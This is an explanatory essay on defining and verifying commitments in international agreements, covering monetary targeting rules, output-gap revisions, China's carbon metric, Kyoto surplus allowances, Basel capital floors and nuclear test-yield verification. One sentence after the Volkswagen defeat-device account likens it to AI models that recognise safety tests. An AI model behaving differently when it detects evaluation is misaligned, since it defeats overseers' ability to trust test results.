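- Home prices: π(t) = κ[y(t) + (1−n)ψq(t) + u(t)] + βEπ(t+1)
- Foreign prices: π′(t) = κ′[y′(t) − nψq(t) + u′(t)] + βEπ′(t+1)
- The relative price: q(t) = [y(t) − y′(t)]/θ

Finding the best joint policy starts with attaching a multiplier to each constraint. Each multiplier measures how much worse off its constraint makes the two countries. The multipliers are *m* for home prices, *m′* for foreign prices and *s* for the relative price. The derivation then takes four steps.

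1. Setting the effect of a small change in each gap to zero gives y = m + (1−n)s/θ for home output, y′ = m′ − ns/θ for foreign output, and θψq = ψ(m − m′) − s for the relative price.
2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y − y′ = m − m′ + s/θ. The left side equals θq, by the relative-price constraint.
3. Multiplying this by ψ and comparing it with the third equation gives s(1 + ψ/θ) = 0. The bracket is always positive, so *s* must be zero, which leaves y = m and y′ = m′.
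4. Doing the same for home inflation gives σπ(t) = −[m(t) − m(t−1)]. Replacing *m* with *y* produces the home country's rule, and the foreign rule follows in the same way.

The two rules are

σπ(t) = −[y(t) − y(t−1)] and σπ′(t) = −[y′(t) − y′(t−1)]

The paper prints the home rule as σ(ρ+η)π(t) = y(t) − y(t−1), but this seems to be a mistake. The version above follows from the paper's first-order conditions and matches its statement that the output gap moves in the opposite direction to the price level. The corrected rule also has the same form as Svensson's rule for one country, with an inflation target of zero and 1/σ in place of λ/α.

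Step 3 makes the result useful for an agreement. The two output gaps fully determine the relative price, so once both are where they should be, the relative price needs no separate target. Each country's rule therefore contains only its own inflation and output gap, and not the partner's results, the exchange rate or the shocks.

Suppose σ is 10 and a mark-up shock takes the home output gap from zero to −2 per cent in one quarter. The rule requires producer prices to rise by 0.2 per cent in that quarter. If the gap then returns to zero, prices must fall by the same 0.2 per cent. A partner could check this from the home country's published statistics without knowing what caused the shock or what interest rate the bank had chosen. If prices had risen by 0.6 per cent, it would know that the bank had allowed too much inflation. The check also works over longer periods, because σ times the total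 change in prices should equal the total fall in the output gap.

The partner does need to agree on what the output gap is, which is difficult even in theory because efficient output at home depends on productivity in both countries. With equal populations, ρ = 2, θ = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a shock that lets foreign producers make 1 per cent more with the same effort lowers efficient output at home by about 0.11 per cent. So although the rule contains only home variables, calculating the output gap requires foreign data.

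A companion paper, *Designing targeting rules for international monetary policy cooperation* (Benigno and Benigno 2003, published in a journal in 2006), also derives targeting rules that reproduce the cooperative outcome. Those rules use output growth and two measures of inflation, one for domestic output and one for consumer prices. A central bank has less control over consumer prices because they include imports and so depend partly on the partner and the exchange rate. The 2008 paper has a simpler rule because it assumes that a subsidy normally cancels out the effect of firms' market power, while the companion paper covers the more general case.

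### Giving each bank its own objective

The main proposal of the 2008 paper is to give each central bank an objective instead of a targeting rule. Each bank minimises w·y² + (σ/κ)·π² for its own country and takes the other's inflation as given. The banks don't need to cooperate after that, provided that whoever writes their mandates chooses the right weight *w* on output. For the home country it is

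w = [θ(ρ+η) + (1−ρθ)] / [θ(ρ+η) + n(1−ρθ)]

and for the foreign country 1−n replaces *n* in the denominator. With the same numbers as before, θ(ρ+η) is 3.75 and 1−ρθ is −2. The weight is therefore 1.75/2.75, or about 0.64, for both countries. A weight of 1 would be right for an economy that did not trade.

A weight on output below 1 corrects a bias towards expansion by making the bank care relatively more about inflation. When ρθ is above 1, as it is here, a bank acting alone does too little to restrain output after a mark-up shock and accepts too much inflation. In this example, a bank with a weight of 1 would let prices rise 57 per cent more than the cooperative rule allows for a given fall in the output gap.

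Countries that are more open to trade need more correction. If the home country had a quarter of the population, its weight would be 0.54 and its larger partner's would be 0.78.

These weights are a fragile basis for an agreement because they depend on how readily people switch between home and foreign goods, which the parties may well dispute. If θ were 0.4 instead of 1.5, the weight with equal populations would be 1.09. The bias would then reverse, and each bank would hold output down too much in order to push part of the shock onto its partner. The targeting rule would not change, because σ is its only parameter.

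Partners also can't observe a bank's objective, only what it does. If both banks pursue the objectives that Benigno and Benigno assign them, their results will satisfy the same two targeting rules as before. It therefore seems better for an agreement to state the rules, even if each country also writes the matching objective into its central bank's mandate.

### Where the result stops holding

The derivation assumes that exporters set prices in their own currency, so that a fall in the exchange rate immediately makes a country's goods cheaper abroad, and that financial markets let people in the two countries insure each other fully against bad luck. *Optimal Monetary Policy in Open Economies*, a survey chapter by Giancarlo Corsetti, Luca Dedola and Sylvain Leduc, confirms that purely domestic rules are best for cooperating countries under these conditions, then drops both assumptions. If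 exporters set prices in the buyer's currency, or insurance is incomplete, the best rules also have to respond to misaligned exchange rates and to imbalances in demand between the countries. Neither country could then keep its promise by looking only at its own economy, and when the exchange rate moved, the two would again have to work out who was responsible.

The rules also assume that both banks will keep to the plan. Fujiwara, Kam and Sunakawa (2015) examine this assumption in a two-country model based on the Benignos' earlier paper. They find that when the two countries' shocks differ in size, the home country has an incentive to abandon cooperation after a mark-up shock of its own. They design a contract whose terms vary with circumstances so that both countries always prefer to stay in, but this changes how inflation and output respond to shocks. The parties may therefore have to replace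 the rule that is best in theory with one they will keep.

### When the parties believe different models

The Benignos' two banks agree on how the world economy works, but real governments often don't. The twelve models that differed on how a monetary expansion affects output abroad also differed on its effects at home. A US monetary expansion worsened the US current account in eight of the eleven models that produced a result, but not in the other three.

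Frankel and Katharine Rockett used ten of these models to form their 1,000 combinations of what the Americans believe, what the foreign side believes and what is true. In each combination, the two sides look for a package of policy changes that each side's own model predicts will benefit it. They can usually find one, even if neither understands why the other accepts it. The other countries fared much as the United States did.

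| | Better off | Worse off | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 546 | 321 | 133 |
| Other OECD countries | 539 | 327 | 134 |

Each side lost in about a third of the cases. Agreeing on a model helped little, because the two sides could agree on the wrong one. In the 100 cases where they shared a model, the United States gained in 65 per cent and the other countries in 59 per cent. Those figures include the ten cases where the shared model was true and cooperation was very unlikely to fail.

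Atish Ghosh and Paul Masson were among the critics who said that real policymakers would hedge. They argued that uncertainty becomes a reason to cooperate if policymakers assign each model an appropriate probability. When Frankel let governments hedge across the models, cooperation helped the United States in only 20 per cent of cases and the other countries in 60 per cent.

He accepts that Ghosh and Masson's argument is logically correct, but only if all governments use the best available probabilities and so hold the same views. He adds that their argument concerns expected results, whereas actual results are what count. A president who made a reasonable bet may still have damaged the economy. The point about shared views is stronger. Any decision under uncertainty can turn out badly, so that risk alone is not a reason to refuse an agreement. But governments that disagree about the probabilities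 can sign a bargain that was a poor bet from the start.

Other critics, including Gerald Holtham and Andrew Hughes Hallett, would exclude bargains in which one side expects the other to lose, because the loser would soon withdraw. Frankel replies that the loser still believes its own model, so it may blame a disappointing year on bad luck and keep to the agreement.

Better knowledge may be worth more than the agreement itself. Frankel and Rockett compared the gains from cooperation with the gains to a government that discovered the true model and adjusted its policy alone. The discovery was worth more in nine of fifteen cases for the United States and in twelve of sixteen for the other countries.

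The bargains in these experiments were about policy settings, such as how fast to expand the money supply. Targeting rules would avoid part of the problem, because two central banks can follow them while disagreeing about how interest rates affect spending. The banks would still have to agree on how output affects inflation, because that determines what the rule requires.

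## Defining the measure

The two central banks in the last section could check each other's promises against published figures if they agreed on what the output gap was. Even after parties agree on an aim and a number, they must still decide which variable to measure, what it includes, which baseline to measure change from, whether to divide by something such as GDP, which period counts, whose data to use, and how to handle later revisions to the data.

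### The variable

Measuring the output gap is hard because nobody can observe an economy's potential output. Economists estimate it by fitting a trend through past output. When growth slows, they can't tell whether output has fallen below the trend or the trend itself has slowed until they have data from later years.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much estimates of the output gap change with hindsight. They applied eight standard methods to the American output figures available in each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, then repeated the exercise with figures published in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. For five of the eight methods, the first estimate had the wrong sign more than 40 per cent of the time. Models that also used inflation data did no better, because they had more parameters to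 estimate, which added error. The Federal Reserve's staff, who could add their own judgment, did similarly. The typical revision to their estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s was 2.84 percentage points, while the gap itself typically varied by 2.44.

How much an error in the gap matters depends on how the target uses the gap. The Taylor rule adds half the gap to the interest rate, so an error of 2.84 points moves the rate by 1.4 points. The Benignos' rule uses only the change in the gap from one quarter to the next, which helps because the errors are persistent. If the errors are typically 2 points and have a correlation of 0.9 between successive quarters, within the range that Orphanides and van Norden found, the typical error in the change is 2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.9 points. With σ at 10, this shifts the inflation that the rule requires by 0.09 points. In the earlier example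 the rule required 0.2 per cent, so a partner could still tell that 0.6 per cent was too much, but could not be confident about 0.3.

Until 2024, the European Union's fiscal rules relied partly on the structural balance, which is the budget balance after removing one-off items and a disputed estimate of the effect of booms and recessions. Bruegel's *The implications of the European Union's new fiscal rules* (2024) explains that the European Commission still uses a structural balance to work out how steep each country's net expenditure path should be. But the disputed estimate now enters mainly when the parties set the target, and they test compliance against spending they can observe. Other agreements could also limit disputed estimates mainly to setting the target and test compliance against something observable.

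### The boundary

China's plan for 2021–25 included an 18 per cent cut in carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP. According to *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026), the official annual figures added up to a cut of only 12.4 per cent. In March 2026, the government reported a cut of 17.7 per cent for the same five years.

It had changed which emissions counted. The old boundary included fossil fuels that industry burned for energy or used as raw material for chemicals, but left out carbon dioxide released by processes such as cement-making. The new boundary includes these process emissions and leaves out fossil fuels used as raw material. Cement output had fallen by 30 per cent as construction slowed, and the chemical industry had boomed, so both changes improved the result.

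They don't seem to explain all of the improvement. Under the old boundary, emissions rose by about 1,430 million tonnes. Myllyvirta's reconstruction of the new one gives a rise of 1,070 million, but the official figure implies only 690 million. The government hasn't published the full definition, so outsiders can't tell whether it excluded the missing 380 million tonnes or failed to measure them.

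In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, three energy specialists defend the change. They say that local officials' binding target now covers emissions from cement and steel, and that China's international pledge for 2030 rests on the national emissions inventory, which this domestic indicator can't alter. Both points are reasonable, but China still missed its 2021–25 target under the old boundary, by the specialists' own estimate of a 13 to 15 per cent cut. A government can widen the boundary for future targets and still judge past ones by the boundary in force when it set them.

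The change also makes the next target harder to interpret. LSE researchers calculate that China needed a 23 per cent cut in 2026–30 to fulfil its international pledge, but the government chose a target of 17 per cent under the new definition.

### The baseline

The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to bring their joint emissions in 2008–12 at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level (Woerdman, *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*, 2005). Russia and Ukraine promised only to stay at their 1990 levels. By the 1997 Kyoto conference, the collapse of Soviet industry had already reduced both countries' emissions far below those levels.

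The protocol made this slack valuable. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Menace* describes how each country received one allowance for every tonne it could emit, and could carry unused allowances into the next period. It could also sell them, and critics called the surplus "hot air" because no one had cut emissions to create it. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* forecast that Russia's surplus would be between 9 and 900 million tonnes of carbon, or up to about 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Point Carbon (2012) put Russia's surplus at 5.8 billion tonnes and all other countries' at 7.3 billion, compared with an estimated demand of 11.5 million. The forecast covered only carbon dioxide from energy, so the comparison is rough, but even its highest scenario was probably too low.

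Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Four Key Lessons for the 2015 Paris Agreement*, report that the 36 countries still taking part in the Kyoto Protocol had promised a joint emissions cut of 4 per cent and achieved 24 per cent. They attribute the excess mainly to "hot air", the surplus allowances held by former Eastern bloc countries whose emissions had fallen when their economies collapsed.

A later baseline would have removed much of the surplus, but it would also have favoured countries that had put off cutting, because their emissions were still high. A baseline year in the future would be worse, since a party could raise its emissions before then. An average of several recent years is safer, especially if the parties compare the proposed target with a forecast of what would happen without new policy. In Russia's case, even the lowest forecast showed a surplus.

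### The denominator

Intensity targets appeal to growing economies because they allow emissions to rise with output. China's GDP grew by roughly 30 per cent in 2021–25, so even a full 18 per cent cut in intensity would have let emissions rise by about 7 per cent.

Because the measure divides by GDP, a party's result can also change when its emissions have not. If Chinese statisticians raised their estimate of GDP in 2025 by 3 per cent and left the 2020 estimate unchanged, the original 12.4 per cent cut would become about 15 per cent. Raising both estimates by the same proportion would not change the result.

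A limit set as a share of GDP changes when statisticians revise GDP. *Real-Time Analysis of the Revisions to the Structural Position of Public Finances* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2021) notes that the first official estimate of Britain's 2009 deficit was 11.5 per cent of GDP. By 2020 the figure was 10.0 per cent. Statisticians had lowered their estimate of the deficit in pounds by only 3 per cent, but they had raised their estimate of GDP by 11 per cent, largely because of new accounting standards. Any limit set as a share of that year's GDP therefore rose by 11 per cent in pounds. The parties to an agreement can avoid this by promising a quantity, such as tonnes, or by naming the edition of the GDP figures that they will use.

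### The time window

The shorter the measurement period, the more chance affects whether a target is met. Lake Erie's central basin met its phosphorus target in only one of eleven years, and that year was dry, so the result is weak evidence about farming. Kyoto's five-year total was less exposed to chance because a mild winter could offset a harsh one.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 shows the risk of measuring compliance on a single date. It limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. But the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that they had to report their totals only once, on 31 December 2012. The treaty was due to expire the same day. Either country could have exceeded the limit until the day before and again from the day after. New START replaced the treaty in 2011, before the limit applied,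 and required new figures every six months.

### The data source

Countries can count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this through *counting rules*, agreed conventions for what counts towards a target and by how much. Each side counted the other's launchers, assumed every launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads a shared database assigned to that type of missile.

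The US State Department's *START Treaty* accounted for the possibility that a country might test a missile with fewer warheads than it could carry. The number of warheads counted for a new type of missile was normally the most it had released in a flight test, and rehearsing a release counted as releasing one. Some new types also had a minimum count, calculated by dividing 40 per cent of the missile's payload by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it and rounding down. Where the minimum applied, a missile that could carry 1,200 kilograms and was tested with a single 100-kilogram warhead would count as having at least four.

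The rules for bombers were much more generous. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles normally counted as 10 warheads, though it could carry 20. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, though it could carry 16 or more. The rules changed in each later treaty.

| Treaty | Warheads on missiles | Weapons for bombers |
|---|---|---|
| START, 1991 | A fixed number for each type of missile | 10 for an American bomber with long-range cruise missiles, 8 for a Soviet one, 1 for other nuclear bombers |
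| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Each side used its own definition | The United States counted weapons at bomber bases, and Russia counted none |
| New START, 2010 | The actual number on each missile | 1 for each nuclear bomber |

New START could use the actual number of warheads on missiles because it let inspectors visit bases and check a missile of their choice. Inspectors would have found no nuclear weapons on bombers because, according to the Arms Control Association, neither country normally keeps them on board. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, a number the association calls somewhat arbitrary.

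Kristensen (2010) estimated that this rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. American officials said they had wanted to count the real number, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Whether leaving these warheads out was an error depends on what the parties meant to limit. A bomb in a bunker is less ready for use than a warhead on a missile, and the rule gave each side a number that the other could check. But that number was a poor measure of the size of either arsenal. The new limit was 30 per cent below the old one, but Kristensen found that each country could keep almost as many warheads as before.

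### Later revisions

Burriel and colleagues also show that governments can act on figures that later change. They compared the first official estimates of the structural balance in 14 EU countries and Britain with the estimates available in 2020. For 2003–07 the first estimates averaged close to zero, so no correction seemed necessary. The 2020 estimates were worse by 1.3 per cent of GDP on average and by 4.5 per cent in Greece, while Germany's hardly changed. For 2008–15 the average revision was 0.09 per cent of GDP, so the large revisions for the boom years may have been exceptional.

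In the American data, the main cause of revisions was uncertainty about the trend. In Europe, changes to the published figures for GDP, spending and revenue mattered just as much. Choosing an observable variable therefore reduces revisions but doesn't eliminate them.

It seems unfair to find a government in breach because of data that nobody had at the time, but if the first figure is final, a government gains by publishing one that makes it look good. The Kyoto Protocol handled this with deadlines. The UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual for the second commitment period* (2017) sets out a sequence of initial reports, reviews, annual accounts and a final "true-up". Reviewers checked a country's baseline data at the start, and its total allowance then stayed fixed. After the period ended, they checked its emissions, and the country had a last chance to buy any allowances it lacked before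 the final judgment.

A change of method needs different treatment from a corrected error. The parties should recalculate the baseline and the result in the same way, but this may not be enough if the target was set under the old method. China seems to have applied its new boundary to both 2020 and 2025 but kept its 18 per cent target, which planners had chosen with the old boundary in mind.

### What happens once the measure is a target

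In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers more broadly to the way measures get worse when people turn them into targets. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

Some measures are only correlated with the aim, and these can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a party's score is the sum of its real improvement and luck, which are independent and vary equally. A party that scores 10 points above average will typically have improved by only 5 points more than average. If an agreement rewards the highest scores, half of what it rewards is luck. The correlation can also disappear, as it did between American money growth and spending in the 1980s. Measuring over a longer period reduces the role of luck, and regular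 reviews let the parties replace a measure that has stopped working.

A party can also change the measured figure without advancing the aim. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted a bomber's weapons only if they were on the aircraft or in storage at its base. Kristensen reports that it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles to central storage sites, where they no longer counted. This made them slower to use, which has some value, but it destroyed none of them. China may have created a similar temptation in 2024, when it excluded fossil fuels used as raw material from its measure of energy intensity. Myllyvirta calls this a major incentive to expand the chemical industry. Raw material rose from 7 to 13 per cent of fossil-fuel use between 2020 and 2025, but some of that growth came before the change, so the incentive can't explain all of it.

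Under international rules from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, a bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. It calculates these by multiplying each loan by a weight that reflects its risk. Large banks may estimate this risk with their own models, so a more optimistic model makes a bank look safer even if its loans stay the same.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) examined these models. According to Better Regulation, 32 large international banks assessed the same borrowers and loans, so any differences had to come from their models or their supervisors. The banks' estimates of the likelihood of default and the resulting losses showed "notable dispersion". The differences could move a 10 per cent capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks were closer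 together. A similar Basel Committee exercise on trading portfolios found more variation in complex positions.

These exercises suggest that two banks with identical loans could report different ratios, which matters more for checking compliance than the banks' motives. They don't prove that banks chose low estimates on purpose. Most of the borrowers were of a kind that rarely defaults, so even honest banks had little evidence on which to base their estimates. The committee also warned that hypothetical portfolios show potential rather than actual variation.

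The committee responded in 2017 with an *output floor*. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives, however low the bank's own estimates are. For example, a bank with €10 billion of capital might have risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard formula and €50 billion under its own models. Its capital ratio would be 20 per cent without the floor and 13.8 per cent with it. The floor limits what a bank can gain from optimistic models, but it also penalizes banks whose loans are safer than the formula assumes.

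The hardest problem arises when a party can detect the test. Regulators used to measure car exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Better definitions would not have prevented it, because the regulators were already measuring the right gas against a clear limit. AI models that recognise safety tests pose the same problem.

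### Which remedies worked

Testing cars on the road has the best record. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017, and researchers measuring exhaust from passing traffic have since found that diesel cars that had to pass these tests emit much less nitrogen oxide than those that did not. Software can still check for signs of a test, but there are far fewer of them in ordinary traffic.

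New START's inspections used a similar principle. The host had to declare how many warheads each missile at the base carried before the inspectors chose a missile to check, so hiding extra warheads on any of them was risky. Nobody can say how much cheating this prevented, but it allowed the parties to stop relying on assumed warhead counts for missiles.

The repairs to the Kyoto Protocol only partly worked. Carbon Market Watch (2013) explains that governments meeting in Doha in 2012 limited the allowances for the second period so that no country could build up a new surplus. Countries outside the second period, including Russia, could not sell their old surplus to those inside it, and several governments promised not to buy any. But the old surplus still existed, and the first period's results stood. PBL, a Dutch research institute, had earlier warned that cancelling Russia's surplus against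 its will might drive the country out of the agreement.

It is too early to judge the output floor. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* describes fragmented implementation of the wider package across the European Union, Britain and the United States, so their banks may still report ratios that aren't comparable.

### A vague promise, rewritten

Suppose a country that emitted an average of 500 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year in 2022–24 promises to "reduce emissions substantially". It would be hard to show that the country had broken this promise. A verifiable promise might be to emit no more than 1,750 million tonnes in total from 2031 to 2035, which is 30 per cent below its 2022–24 rate. The agreement would then define the terms used in that promise.

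| Decision | What the agreement specifies | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Tonnes of greenhouse gases, with fixed rates for converting each gas into carbon dioxide | Estimates of something nobody can observe |
| Boundary | All emissions within the country from energy, industry, farming and waste, but not forests. Any change applies only to later targets | China's new scope |
| Baseline | The average for 2022–24, after outside reviewers have checked it and compared the target with a forecast | Russia's surplus |
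| Denominator | None | Revised GDP |
| Time window | The five-year total, with a report every year. The country can't sell unused tonnes or carry them forward | A lucky year, or a single reporting date |
| Data source | The national inventory, which reviewers check against fuel sales and surprise visits to plants of their choice | Test-detecting software |
| Later revisions | Figures published by the end of 2037 are final. If measurement methods improve, reviewers recalculate both periods and adjust the limit to keep the cut at 30 per cent | Results that change after the judgment |

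If the inventory shows 1,760 million tonnes, the country may have broken its promise, or the inventory may be slightly wrong. The parties still have to decide how large an excess counts as a breach and how often they are willing to accuse a country wrongly.

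## Setting the limit and testing for a breach

Suppose the inventory in the last example is accurate to within 3 per cent, 95 times out of 100. If a country emitted exactly its limit of 1,750 million tonnes, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that its inventory figure would be 1,760 million or higher. A figure of 1,760 million is therefore weak evidence that the country broke its promise.

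The parties can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a finding of breach against a party that complied, and a *missed violation* is a finding of compliance for a party that didn't. If the parties find a breach only when estimated emissions exceed 1,794 million tonnes, a country exactly at its limit faces a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but a country that emitted 1,794 million tonnes will go undetected half the time. Lowering the threshold to 1,760 million would catch that country nine times in ten, but would also wrongly find the compliant country in breach more than a third of the time. With the same data, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other, but more or better data can reduce both.

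An agreement therefore needs two numbers: the limit, and the higher reading at which the parties will find a breach.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the 1980s arguing over seismic readings slightly above a treaty limit. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of 150 probably had little to do with ease of verification. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, and the highest interfered least with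 American weapons programmes.

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe it. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation.

The Americans had no instruments at the Soviet test sites and estimated yields from seismic waves. They first averaged the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude *M*, then converted it to a yield *q* in kilotons with an equation of the form

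M = A + B·log(q) + correction

*A* and *B* came from American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, whose yields were known. The correction allowed for differences in geology between test sites.

### What a factor of two means

Seismologists describe the accuracy of such an estimate with a *factor of uncertainty*. If the factor is 2, the true yield lies between half and double the estimate 95 times out of 100. American officials usually gave 2 as the factor for Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that existing methods could reduce this uncertainty. Combining several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the factor to about 1.5, and calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would reduce it to 1.3, the figure for Nevada.

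Combining methods reduces uncertainty because their random errors are largely independent. If *n* methods are each uncertain by a factor of *K*, their combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*. For example, combining three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5.

The table below shows the practical difference, assuming that the parties will accept a 2.5 per cent chance of accusing a country over a test of exactly 150 kilotons, that random errors in the logarithm of the yield are normally distributed, and that the geological correction is right.

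| Factor of uncertainty | Reading needed for a finding of breach | Chance of catching one 200-kiloton test | Chance of catching one 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 58% | Over 99.9% |

In 1987 a Defense Department witness told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a true yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test would produce a reading of 150 or less fewer than one time in 40. The chance of this happening in two such tests in a row is about one in 1,600. These figures are right, but a cheat needs only a reading too low to support an accusation, and in the first row of the table half of all 300-kiloton tests would produce one. The Office recognised this and replied that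 a cheat can't control random errors, so its 300-kiloton test might just as easily look like 450. A cheat's risk also grows with each test. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, ten tests at 200 kilotons would have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one reading above 300.

Repeated testing can also make an honest party appear to have broken the limit. If the Soviet Union tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons and the factor was 2, the chance of at least one reading of 225 or more would be 92 per cent. An accuser who could pick the highest reading from a long series would nearly always find an apparent breach. The parties can avoid this by judging the whole series together, or by raising the line as the number of tests grows.

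The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation, much as police ignore a driver doing 58 in a 55-mile-an-hour zone but stop one doing 65. How often that threshold would flag a compliant test depends on the uncertainty of the measurement. About 6 per cent of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would give readings above 185 if the uncertainty factor were 1.3, rising to 28 per cent if it were 2.

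### How a biased estimate became an accusation

Taking more readings doesn't reduce an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits the wave well. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore had a magnitude about 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than one of the same size in Nevada, and a formula based on Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The Americans had seen this effect in their own 1965 test on an Alaskan island, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

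When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

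Correcting for only half the difference may have caused many false alarms. The government kept the value of *B* secret, but 0.75 is plausible. At that value, a magnitude difference of 0.35 would inflate the estimated yield 2.9 times. Correcting for half the difference would leave estimates 1.7 times too high, so a legal 150-kiloton test would typically look like one of about 257 kilotons. With an uncertainty factor of 2 and a finding of breach at 300 kilotons, the chance of a false alarm on each such test would be about 33 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent without the bias. A more precise instrument with the same bias, an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and a finding of breach at 195 kilotons would give a false alarm 98 per cent of the time.

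The government later increased the correction several times, which made its estimates less biased, but the accusations became public. In a report reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984), President Reagan told Congress that the evidence was "ambiguous" and allowed no definitive conclusion, yet indicated a "likely violation" by the Soviet Union. His administration repeated the charge for years. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the charge to a failure to account properly for the difference between the sites.

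Officials were divided as well. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister recalls that six agencies split three to three in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, but the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office did, and Reagan sided with them. The dispute was over the size of the correction.

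The accusers had two main arguments. The first was that several Soviet tests had higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but the geology could explain this. The second was that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect, which suggested that the Soviet Union had complied at first and then stopped. But the same pattern had appeared there in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic.

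The full set of readings fits compliance better. Even with a correction smaller than the best estimate, only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above 150 kilotons, and the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Using a correction of 0.35, one group of seismologists estimated the six largest Kazakh explosions of 1976–86 at between 140 and 161 kilotons, with an average just under 150. The largest readings in any series tend to include upward errors, so these estimates are stronger evidence of compliance than they first appear.

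In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency defended the charge by arguing that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Although a wide margin of error makes it harder to show that a country has complied, it doesn't make a violation any more likely.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration gave the method an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Like seismic estimates, it depends on knowing the local rock. It also depends on placing the cable precisely, since an error of one metre in its distance from the bomb throws off the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by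 about 50 kilotons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's site, first in Nevada on 17 August and then at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. After the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). But the *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140, as planned. The American ambassador to the talks said that the yield was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could easily give a reading of 163 for an explosion below the limit. With the same allowance for error, many of the Soviet tests would not have counted as breaches either.

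The experiment still helped settle the dispute, because measurements at Semipalatinsk gave the Americans an independent check on their seismic formula. In 1990 George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the finding of "likely" violations. New verification rules followed in June, providing for both seismic and CORRTEX-style measurement of large tests. The treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

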